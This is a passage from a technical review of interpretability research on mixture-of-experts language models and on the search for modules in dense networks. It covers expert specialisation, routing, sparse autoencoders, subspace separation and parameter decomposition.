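A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. An ordinary, or dense, model has one such network per layer. An MoE model instead has *N* smaller ones, the experts, and a router that selects *k* of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight at a time. The output of the expert layer is

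*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*),

where *x* is the hidden state, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum runs over the selected experts.

The router chooses experts for each token by multiplying the hidden state by a table of learned weights, which gives one score *s*ᵢ per expert. It converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, *e*^*s*ᵢ / Σ *e*^*s*ⱼ. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the model uses the top two experts and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The model doesn't run the other two, so it can store a great deal while doing little computation per token.

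Without intervention, a model tends to rely on a few experts during training and leave the rest undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty for uneven use. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) analyses a simplified version that adds up the squared differences between each expert's average probability and 1/*N*. With four experts, the penalty is zero if each averages 0.25, and 0.27 if one averages 0.7 and the others average 0.1 each.

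This penalty does not encourage recognisable specialisation among experts, and may discourage it. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that a small training batch may contain texts on only a few subjects, in which case the router has to spread each subject over many experts to use them all equally. The developers of Mixtral, an early open MoE model with eight experts per layer, were surprised to find no obvious relation between a text's topic and the experts that processed it.

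### Neurons inside experts

An expert could still be easier to interpret than a dense network if its neurons were less polysemantic. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested this on six MoE and six dense models in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They used 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of mathematical formulas, features of code, and simple properties of text such as capital letters. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, and trained probes limited to a few neurons. If a probe with a single neuron does as well as one with 64, the model has a neuron that tracks the concept.

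For many concepts, the best single neuron in an MoE model was almost perfect, while dense models did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 6%, did better than Mixtral, which uses 25%. OLMoE, an open model with about seven billion parameters in total, also beat a dense model of the same size from the same family.

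The comparison favours MoE models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it, and reported the score of the best expert in the best layer. In a dense model they could choose only among layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, whereas the dense Qwen model in the study has 36 layers.

Chance raises the best probe's accuracy more when there are more probes and each is tested on fewer tokens. On average, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, and a quarter of those, about 78, are used for testing. If every probe guessed independently on balanced data, the best of 6,144 would be right about 71% of the time, compared with about 53% for the best of 36 dense layers tested on 1,250 tokens each. Mixtral falls in between, with 256 experts and about 310 test tokens for each, so chance could also produce part of the trend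 with sparser routing.

The router's filtering might explain some of the near-perfect scores, though lucky guesses can't. The 5,000 tokens are balanced before the filtering but may not be afterwards. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive examples, a probe that always predicts "positive" without using any neuron scores 0.97 on F1, the measure used for the image modules in the previous section. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, but they consider this appropriate because an expert never processes the other tokens.

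Their results are good evidence that some expert often has a neuron that is useful for recognising a given concept among the tokens that expert receives. They are much weaker evidence about typical neurons, because the method looks for the best one, and a neuron that detects verbs may also respond to something outside the 58 concepts. A stricter comparison would rebalance the filtered tokens, choose the expert on one set of tokens and test it on another, and filter the dense model's tokens in the same way. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) provides independent support from small artificial networks, which had less superposition when routing was sparser, as Herbst and colleagues report.

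### One-sentence labels

Herbst and colleagues then labelled about a thousand whole experts in three models. For each expert, they found the passages where it made its largest contribution to the hidden state, measured as the size of *g*ᵢ(*x*)*E*ᵢ(*x*). They gave 20 of these passages to a language model, which wrote a one-sentence description. A second language model then received 20 new passages and had to pick out the ten on which the expert had been highly active, using only the description. Most descriptions scored above 0.8.

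Some experts have very narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in mathematical formulas. Another continues the rules of role-playing games, for example by predicting "modifier" after "add your Strength". One in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in specific tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology.

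As further support, they divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In deep layers the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they interpret as a sign of narrow specialisation. But merging clusters can only hide differences, so the finest division tends to show the largest difference even for an expert with a broad subject.

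Another test of the labels used 20 new sentences written for each of 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for instance, the expert should run at the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. That is a weak requirement, because only eight experts run for each token. On sentences written for other experts, it ran in 20% of cases, while a randomly chosen expert would run in 12.5%. The contrast between the two kinds of sentence is still evidence that the labels help predict when an expert runs. The test didn't involve removing the expert, so it can't show how the model would behave without it.

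A few prominent examples can produce a convincing label that covers only a fraction of what an expert does. One expert was labelled as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming", but it responded to places where almost any action verb could follow, and the description matched only one in ten of its passages. Another was labelled as completing abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages, but it also completed "Answers", "jungle" and file paths.

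### What experts are selected for

According to Lasy and colleagues, such partial labels are to be expected. They distinguish domain specialisation, in which each expert would handle one coherent subject such as medicine, from superposed specialisation, in which each could handle a collection of unrelated narrow topics. A layer has far fewer experts than there are topics, so experts must handle several topics in either case, but those topics need not be related.

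Superposed specialisation could be useful to the model. Two topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, much as two rare features can share neurons. Closely related topics often occur together, so they are more likely to interfere with each other.

Lasy and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each expert, they selected the 20 SAE features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had a single narrow subject, all 20 features would be in one cluster. If the features were assigned at random to 50 clusters of equal size, they would occupy

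50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The measured averages were 11.3 for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, each in one deep layer. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

Eleven clusters is far more than one, but a broad domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so one is a strict standard. However, the figure of 16.6 is too high if some clusters are much larger than others, because random features would then often land in the same large cluster. This could explain some of the apparent coherence. The researchers also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which leaves out whatever several experts have in common. The evidence that experts don't each cover a single narrow subject is strong, but the evidence on how related an expert's topics are is weaker.

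Grouping the evidence by feature also gave better explanations. Lasy and colleagues showed a language model examples for 45 features per expert and asked for one description that kept distinct cases separate. They tested each description on 100 passages, 15 of which contained tokens sent to that expert. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
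| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the largest contributions (the method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| SAE features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

A score of 0.49 is an improvement, but it is too low for the descriptions to be a reliable guide. On gpt-oss-20b, someone using them would say "yes" to about 20 of the 100 passages. About half of those answers would be right, and the person would miss about five of the 15 passages where "yes" was correct.

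Herbst and colleagues' method scored above 0.8 in their own test but 0.31 in the later one, mostly because the tests differ. Their test used the passages where each expert contributed most, and half of them were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. The later test included ordinary passages in which the router had selected the expert, and its scorer applied a stricter standard for a match. On OLMoE, 19% of the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

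### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain selection without referring to subjects at all. The router only multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table *P*, so for two hidden states *h*₁ and *h*₂,

‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖,

where the bars measure the length of a vector, or for *P* the most it can stretch one. If two hidden states are close together, their scores are too, and the router will probably choose similar experts. The paper proves a tighter version that uses only the directions in which hidden states vary most, and measurements on five models agree with it. The reverse doesn't hold, because very different hidden states can also lead to the same experts.

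Texts on the same subject often have similar hidden states, which would explain the observed differences between subjects. Other properties of a text also matter. Researchers recorded which experts three MoE models used to process solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition problems. Solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60% of their most-used experts. Solutions to different problems by the same writer shared at least as many, so who wrote a solution mattered about as much as which problem it solved.

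The experts a model used on a prompt were a poor guide to those it used while answering. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error by less than 10% on prompts, but by much more on generated text.

This problem affects *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examined routing mostly at the last token of multiple-choice questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted the questions into nine subject areas and compared the experts with the highest average weights in each. In the three models they studied, the sets for different subjects overlapped by about 87%. For a model that uses eight experts, that means sharing about seven. They call the small group that ranks highly in nearly all subjects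 a "standing committee". It had one to five members per layer, and in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 selectable experts received 70.5% of the total weight.

The last token of a multiple-choice question comes just before the answer in every subject, so an expert that helps the model answer in the right format would look like a member of the committee. The researchers repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages and again found small, dominant groups, but with mostly different members. Of the 28 members they list for 14 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, only eight were also on the committee for exam questions in the same layer. About one would be expected by chance, so some experts do seem to have a general role, but most of the committee changes with the type of text.

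They also switched off the committee in single layers. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than a third. They acknowledge that they did not switch off other experts for comparison. Removing experts that receive so much of the weight might do serious damage whatever their role. When the model did answer, it was right less often than it would have been by guessing. The intervention therefore seems to have disrupted how the model gives answers, and the results may be weak evidence about its knowledge or reasoning.

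### What experts write

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, argue that researchers should measure what an expert contributes instead of how often the router selects it. They trained SAEs on the combined output of the experts in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer. Because that output is a weighted sum, they could divide the activation of any active feature exactly among the experts:

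*f* = *b* + Σ *g*ⱼ (*w* · *u*ⱼ).

Here *u*ⱼ is the output of expert *j*, *w* is the direction the feature detects, and *b* is a constant. If *b* is zero and two experts contribute 4 and 1 to a feature's activation of 5, their shares are 80% and 20%. The researchers ignored negative contributions and averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens.

They call an expert dominant for a feature if its average share is at least 20%. Exactly one expert is dominant for 57.4% of features in layer 4, 62.1% in layer 30 and 56.7% in layer 46. Between 4% and 14% of features have no dominant expert. Features are therefore much more closely tied to particular experts than they would be if all 128 contributed equally, at 0.8% each. But a feature's only dominant expert could supply just 25% of it, with the rest spread over many experts that each supply less than 20%.

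Contributions were also more uneven than the router's weights. In layer 30, the largest of the eight weights averaged 0.23, while the largest contribution to an active feature averaged 0.51. Some of this unevenness would occur by chance, but dividing a whole into eight parts at random points gives a largest part of 0.34 on average, well below 0.51.

The features that an expert dominates often share a recognisable theme. For one expert, 86.7% of the sampled feature descriptions were about Java programming, compared with 1.9% for features sampled from the other experts. For another, 78.1% were about geometry, compared with 2.0%. These are selected examples, and not all experts are so uniform. Expert 72 dominates features about algorithms and features about physical fitness, which looks like superposed specialisation.

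Zhuo and colleagues then had a language model group the 128 experts of layer 30 by their labels. It put 28 of them under computing, 20 under mathematics and reasoning, and 21 under the form of text, such as punctuation and document structure. Only one label mentioned art, and that expert also dealt with animals. The researchers suggest that the distribution reflects the training data, whose composition Alibaba hasn't published.

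The results depend on the quality of the SAE, which can split one feature into several or merge one into another. With a million features, it may also have learned separate versions of the same feature for different experts, which would make each version look more specialised. The study covers three layers of one model.

### Selection, neurons and output

Several of these findings are compatible because they concern different things, namely an expert's neurons, its selection by the router, and the features it writes. For example, the router might select one expert for both C code and recipes. Some of the expert's neurons might respond only to code and others only to spices, and it might write features for whichever subject occurs. Its neurons would then be monosemantic, as Herbst and colleagues found for their best examples, but its selection would be polysemantic, as Lasy and colleagues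 found. It could also be the only dominant expert for all the features it writes, as in Zhuo and colleagues' results.

Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about the small artificial networks, where researchers measured how experts store features but not why the router selects them. They also warn against reading too much into experts that matter for a single ability. Other researchers have found that switching off a small set of experts can reliably turn a model's safety refusals on or off. Those experts therefore take part in refusing, but they may also do many other things.

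An expert can also run often without contributing much to a given feature. The committee study measures an expert's importance by the router's weight *g*, which doesn't reflect the size or direction of the expert's output. Zhuo and colleagues found that the ten experts that dominated the most features accounted for at most 30% of all links between experts and the features they dominate, so no small group produced most of the features. This is consistent with a committee at the end of exam questions, because their average covers all positions in a varied collection of text.

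The disagreement about one-sentence labels is more serious. Herbst and colleagues regard an expert as a coherent unit that a short label can describe, whereas Lasy and colleagues think most experts need a list. The low scores in the second test suggest that a short label describes an expert's strongest contributions but misses much of the rest. The list is more useful to an analyst who wants to know when an expert might do something unexpected.

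Differences between the models may also contribute to the disagreement. Zhuo and colleagues' clearest specialists are in a model with 128 experts per layer, while gpt-oss-20b has 32. None of these studies applied all three kinds of measurement to the same experts on the same text. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement is due to the methods.

### Experts designed to be readable

If experts have mixed roles because there are too few of them for all the topics, adding more should help. Jungwoo Park and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with Monet ("mixture of monosemantic experts for transformers"). Lasy and colleagues cite it as evidence that routing becomes more monosemantic when there are many more experts. They draw a similar but more cautious conclusion from another 2025 design, by Xingyi Yang and colleagues, which they note needs more experts than is efficient for a given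 training budget.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) presents a model with 1,024 experts per layer. When "bank" referred to a river bank instead of a financial one, 86% of the experts that processed it were different. The few shared experts mostly handled grammatical words. This is good evidence that the router uses meaning and not just spelling, but it doesn't show that each of those experts has only one function.

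Another approach is to assign roles to experts in advance. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied small classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as a picture and a text. These aren't language models, but they allow a direct test of experts with assigned roles. Some experts are meant to use information found in only one input, another to use information the inputs share, and another to use information that arises only from their combination. Training replaces one input with noise and rewards each expert for changing its output, or keeping it the same, as its role requires.

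The researchers used explanations that rank parts of the input by importance. To test the explanations, they removed the highest-ranked parts and compared the effect with that of removing random parts. They also tried keeping only the highest-ranked parts. These tests measure faithfulness to the evidence behind a prediction, which is narrower than faithfulness to the whole computation. The table shows the results for classifying app screenshots, where larger differences from random are better.

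| Training | Removing the top-ranked parts | Keeping only the top-ranked parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| With assigned roles | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| With a penalty for similar experts | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| With both | 29.1 | 16.2 |

Assigned roles alone made the explanations slightly worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to experts learning similar internal representations despite their different roles. Roles helped when training also penalised that similarity. However, the results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 11.4 over three training runs for the best score in the first column.

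They also created artificial data for which they knew the correct expert. With four experts, equal routing would give each 25% of the weight. The penalty raised the correct expert's weight from 16–31% to 27–42%, depending on the type of data. Even with the penalty, most of the weight went to experts with the wrong role.

### From single experts to sets

Suppose researchers had a good label for every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model never uses an expert alone, and there are

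128! / (8! × 120!) ≈ 1.4 trillion

ways to choose eight of 128. The 1.5 billion tokens in Zhuo and colleagues' data could contain at most about 0.1% of these sets. Mixtral has only 28 possible sets per layer and gpt-oss-20b has 35,960. Designs with more experts make the problem larger, because a layer that chose eight out of 1,024 would have about 3 × 10¹⁹ possible sets.

Combinations of experts are less difficult to analyse than the number of possible sets suggests. Each expert in a layer computes its output independently, and the layer only adds up the weighted outputs. If analysts knew what each expert would output for every hidden state, they could calculate the output of any set without studying each set separately. But a label such as "closes brackets in formulas" doesn't give the direction or size of an expert's output, so the outputs of two experts with unrelated labels could reinforce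 each other or cancel out.

Later layers add to the problem because they respond to the sum. As in the "A and B" example, a neuron in the next layer may switch on only when two particular experts both run, and someone who tested each expert separately would miss this. Simon's near-decomposability would help only if such joint effects were weak. Experts also interact during selection, because an expert with a high score still doesn't run if eight others score higher.

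*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) reports that in six MoE models, the experts selected together for a token tend to write in overlapping directions, and that later experts in a set can still be useful. If experts covered separate parts of the output, an analyst could study each part in isolation. Zhuo and colleagues' results come close to this ideal for over half of the features, each of which is dominated by one expert. The remaining features have several important contributors or many small ones.

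Ye and colleagues propose studying the sequence of experts that a token passes through. They first split each hidden state *h* into two parts:

*h* = *h*(visible) + *h*(blind).

The router's scores depend only on the visible part, because the router's table turns the blind part into zeros. In tests on six models, a probe could predict the current layer's top-ranked expert from the visible part with about 99% accuracy, but the next layer's with only about 35%. A probe predicted the next layer's expert from the blind part with 65% to 75% accuracy. Each layer's router therefore seems to use different information, much of it already present in the part that the previous router couldn't use.

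A token's path through several layers is more specific than the choice of expert in any one layer, because each router sorts tokens in its own way. Ye and colleagues recorded the top-ranked expert in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with the same path often had related meanings. One path contained words for exhibitions in English and Chinese, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons in times of day, in program code and before lists followed different paths. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports similar specialisation, with some paths for punctuation and others for names or verbs of speaking. It also describes a design that encourages consecutive layers to make related choices, which concentrates tokens into fewer paths.

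Paths group tokens by meaning better than single experts do, but there are still so many possible paths that the tokens on any one of them are likely to have something in common. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow 32⁹ paths, or about 35 trillion, even counting only the top-ranked of the four experts that run in each layer. In a related test, a language model judged about 95% of groups interpretable even when the researchers formed them from the blind part of the hidden state, and those groups consisted almost entirely of repetitions of the same token. A path's label also describes which tokens take the path, not what the experts along it compute.

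Intervening on several experts at once would give more direct evidence about composition. Zhuo and colleagues suggest removing an expert to check whether the features it dominates change most. Researchers could extend this by removing two experts and comparing the effect on the model's answers with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A layer of 128 experts has 8,128 pairs, few enough to test. If the effects mostly added up, descriptions of single experts would explain much of what a set does. Pairs with large differences would need their own explanations.

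## The search for modules in networks built without them

Expert boundaries at least show an analyst where one part of a model ends and another begins. A dense language model has no such boundaries between functions, and neither does the inside of an expert, so researchers have to look for modules there after training. The modules they find depend on the unit they start from, which can be a cluster of neurons, a set of directions in the activations, a piece of the weights or a single neuron.

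### Early methods: clusters, masks and pruning

The earliest methods treat a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links, and sort the neurons into groups. As Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, recount, Chihiro Watanabe and colleagues grouped the neurons of each layer by their incoming and outgoing weights in 2018. In 2021 Daniel Filan, whose proposal had started the dispute about laptops, clustered whole networks at once with several colleagues. Their method, spectral clustering, looks for a division with a low "n-cut":

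n-cut = Σ (weight of the links that leave a cluster) / (total weight of the links at its neurons),

where a link inside a cluster counts twice because both its ends are there. Suppose two clusters have an internal weight of 40 each and a weight of 20 between them. Each contributes 20/100, so the n-cut is 0.4. It would be 0 for separate clusters and about 1 for two equal clusters in a randomly wired network.

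A low n-cut shows that a network has clusters, but not that each cluster has a function. Patil and colleagues thought it unclear whether such clusters matched the parts of a task, and Béna and Goodman later found that specialisation can be weak even when the wiring is very modular. The analyst also has to choose how many clusters to look for. Hierarchical clustering avoids that choice by merging similar neurons step by step into a tree, which the analyst can read at any level. But neurons on the same branch may not work together, just as the transistor groups in the 6502 study weren't working units.

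In 2020, Róbert Csordás and colleagues looked for modules by function instead of by wiring. They froze a trained network and trained a mask that switches off as many weights as possible while the network still performs one chosen function. If the masks for two functions keep different weights, the functions appear to be separate. Patil and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the exact functions in advance. Citing the same work, they add that data can only flow through a network along fixed routes, so the network has to learn the same operation again for each set of inputs, whereas a programmer can write a function once and call it on any input. Because a mask is allowed to switch off most of the network, training it can also create a working part that the complete network never uses as a unit. Drori's nonsense task later exposed this weakness in circuits.

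Patil and colleagues wanted to find a task's parts without knowing them in advance, and tested their method on small tasks with a known structure. In one task, the first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. They measured how strongly each input was connected to each output by multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path and adding the products. In networks with one hidden layer, the connections within each half were significantly stronger than those between the halves. In the six deeper designs, the test did not detect the division, although the networks performed the task perfectly. But the measure ignores signs, so it also counts paths whose effects cancel out, like those that Qian and colleagues found in mixed networks.

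To address this, they removed as much of the network as possible. They repeatedly removed the least important neurons and retrained the rest until accuracy fell, then went back a step and continued with smaller cuts. They then did the same with individual weights. Removing neurons first mattered because removing only weights often failed to expose a densely connected function that several outputs share. Finally, they grouped the neurons in each layer that fed the same later neurons, and merged strongly connected groups across layers.

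When a network had to identify two handwritten digits shown side by side, this procedure found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. It was less reliable on a task with several levels, in which three logical functions combined the values of two digits. It usually found the three output modules, but it found the two modules for the individual digits only in deeper networks. It rarely divided the middle layers correctly. In another experiment, shallow networks merged two levels of a five-level function into one module. The hierarchy an analyst recovers can therefore depend on the network's depth as well as on the task.

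Repeated pruning and retraining also produces a new network. Its modules may show how the task *can* be divided, but the original network may have solved it without them. The method worked on tasks with few, clearly separate functions, and worked less well when those functions shared more of their inputs. Zhang more recently found that pruning image-recognition transformers did not simplify the circuits for particular classes, which is a reason not to expect the same success with larger networks.

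Some software engineers wanted modules for a practical purpose, which was to reuse them. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a research lab's overview of its own work, describes how the lab split a trained classifier into one module per class in 2020. People could reuse or replace the modules without retraining, and by the lab's account the modules matched the original's accuracy. The lab extended the method to convolutional image networks in 2022 and to recurrent language networks in 2023, where adding a module could give a translation model another language.

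Such modules have clear names because the engineers define them by the network's outputs. With a module for the digit 3, an analyst knows which part to replace if the network misreads threes, but not how it recognises them. Classes also tend to share features, such as edges and curves, and dividing the network by class does not explain how those features work. The modules are useful in the same way as Python's integration function, which Creel's scientist could call without having seen the code.

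### Three tests for modules that share neurons

All of these methods assign neurons or weights to modules. In Saha and colleagues' view, a network can fail to have separate groups of neurons and still have separate functions, because the boundary between them may run diagonally across the neurons. They look for a map *Q* that converts a layer's activations *h* into new coordinates in three blocks:

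*Qh* = (*z*(A), *z*(B), *z*(rest)).

Block *z*(A) should serve function A, *z*(B) should serve function B, and *z*(rest) holds everything else. In the strictest of the three tests, *Q* may only reorder the neurons, so A and B must use separate neurons. A looser test also allows rotations, defined broadly to include reflections. The loosest allows any reversible linear map, with a limit on how much more it may stretch some directions than others. The tests are nested, because every reordering is a rotation in this broad sense and every rotation is a reversible linear map that stretches all directions equally.

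An example shows the difference between the two looser tests. Suppose A uses one direction in the activations and B uses another at 60 degrees to it. No rotation can put them in separate blocks, because rotations preserve angles and the blocks are at right angles to each other. Removing everything along A's direction therefore also removes half of each signal along B's direction. A linear map can make the two directions perpendicular, and then removing one doesn't affect the other.

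Saha and colleagues scored each division by double dissociation. They switched off one block at every time step while the network ran, measured accuracy on both tasks, and then did the same with the other block. The score is

(smaller of the two intended losses) − (larger of the two side effects),

or zero if this is negative. For example, if removing block A costs 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing block B costs 50 points on task B and 15 on task A, the score is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. Both removals have to be selective for the score to be high.

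They trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons, which process their input over many time steps, on 11 tasks from neuroscience experiments. The main comparison uses two tasks that share no computation, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with softplus neurons, whose activations are never negative, 74% of neurons varied mostly in one of the two tasks. Assigning neurons to tasks on this basis scored 0.59, compared with 0.73 for a rotation and 0.70 for a linear map. Every rotation is a linear map, so a perfect search over linear maps should have scored at least as well as the rotation. The small drop shows that the search for *Q* is imperfect.

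With the tanh rule, which keeps activations between −1 and 1, only 30% of neurons were specialised and the score for neurons was 0.00. An earlier study had found no modular structure in such networks. Searching for a better way to group the neurons raised the score only to 0.08, but rotation raised it to 0.37 and a linear map to 0.47, so the two functions were partly separable, though not by choosing neurons.

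A second experiment had ten networks judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a signal. Here even rotations scored close to zero, while a linear map with 15 dimensions for each function scored 0.28. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and changed accuracy on colour by less than 4%. The single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion accounted for 77% of the variation. The network did not depend on that direction, however, since removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

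The unrestricted mappings in Sutter and colleagues' proof can create the separation themselves, but several control experiments suggest that the maps used here do not. On the motion and colour task, the real maps scored 0.26, random linear maps that stretch space by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The real maps also failed to separate some pairs of tasks. When one task was the same comparison as the other with a delay added, the best score was 0.05. These failures make the successes more credible, because they occur where one would expect the functions to overlap.

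The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate the content of a picture from its artistic style, and the grammar of a sentence from its meaning. In one image transformer, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with only a regrouping of neurons. The methods ranked in a broadly similar order in language models, but the ResNet family of image networks separated style poorly. These measurements show that the two kinds of information occupy different directions. Saha and colleagues did not test what the model could still do with the blocks switched off, which they name as a next step.

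The method also requires the analyst to name the two functions and supply examples of each. It can test whether grammar and meaning are separate, but it can't find a function that nobody has thought of. So far it separates only two functions at a time, and the remaining block may contain information that both use.

### Splitting the weights

A rotation or a sparse autoencoder describes activations but not how the weights compute them. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Lee Sharkey, who helped develop the method, explains it with a hypothetical. If someone had trained a giant mixture of experts and then merged all the experts into one network, parameter decomposition would separate them again.

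Its smallest pieces are rank-one matrices, each of which measures how much of one pattern is present in its input and adds that amount of another pattern to the output. For example, suppose a layer turns *x*₁ and *x*₂ into 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ + 3*x*₂. One piece could compute 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and add it to both outputs. The other could compute *x*₁ − *x*₂, add it to the first output and subtract it from the second. Together they reproduce the layer exactly. If both inputs are 5, the piece for the sum gives the correct outputs, 20 and 20, by itself. The layer could also be divided into one piece for each input, but this case would then need both pieces. If the two inputs are often equal, dividing the layer into sum and difference is better because it needs fewer pieces at a time.

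Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach with three requirements: the components must be faithful to the original parameters, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. The original method took too much computation for all but toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation and made the method less sensitive to its settings. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the newer method uses rank-one components instead of ones the size of the whole network, and a learned estimate of which components each input needs instead of a fixed limit on how many are active.

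*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version. For every piece and every token, a second network estimates an importance *g* between 0 and 1. A piece with a *g* of 0 should be removable, completely or partly and in any combination with other unimportant pieces, without changing the model's output. The test covers different combinations because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so both could pass as unimportant in a test that only removes all unimportant pieces together. Removing either one alone changes the output, so both are important under the stricter test.

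The training objective adds up five penalties, each with its own weight *β*:

*L* = *β*₁*L*(worst removals) + *β*₂*L*(random removals) + *β*₃*L*(importance) + *β*₄*L*(frequency) + *β*₅*L*(remainder).

The first two penalise changes in the model's output when pieces are removed. There are too many combinations of removals to try them all, so the method samples some at random and searches for especially harmful ones. The importance penalty keeps the number of pieces each token needs low. The frequency penalty discourages pieces that are needed very often, which pushes the method to split up pieces that combine unrelated jobs. The last penalty limits how much of the original weights the pieces leave out.

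The largest demonstration so far appears to be Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It covers about 28 million of them, leaving out those that represent individual tokens. The decomposition has 9,972 pieces in use, and processing a token requires 205 of them on average, or about 2%.

With all the pieces switched on, the model's prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Using only the pieces with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training. Searching longer for harmful removals increased the difference from the original output (measured as KL divergence, where 0 means identical predictions) from 0.8 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. The pieces therefore fall well short of the ideal in which every unimportant piece is safe to remove,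 though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be desirable.

The pieces are about as readable as the features from rival methods. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one text of five that did *not* activate a piece. It did about as well as with features from transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers allowed anything from half to four times as many as in the main experiment. By contrast, transcoders used almost all the extra capacity, largely by splitting features into narrower ones. The stable number is some evidence that the decomposition reflects the network and not just the method's settings.

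Parameter decomposition also found computations that cross the network's built-in boundaries, such as those between attention heads, which researchers usually study one at a time. In the second layer of this model, a single pair of pieces produced attention to recent tokens in several heads. When the researchers removed that pair's contribution, the attention to recent tokens disappeared in all of them. One head in the layer attended mostly to the previous token, so the obvious label for it was "previous-token head", but treating each head as a module would have meant describing one computation several times. Other pieces have narrower roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to forms of "to be", and pairs of them help detect phrases like "it is".

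As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues then changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing pieces by hand. Their experiments did not test whether the pieces form a hierarchy. They developed a way to cluster pieces into larger components but rarely used it, because most pieces were interpretable without it. An analyst therefore gets thousands of small pieces and a method for tracing how some of them interact on a given prompt.

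### The case for single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on interpreting neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the best-known examples of neurons that seemed impossible to interpret had ordinary causes. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, had almost no neurons that people could interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

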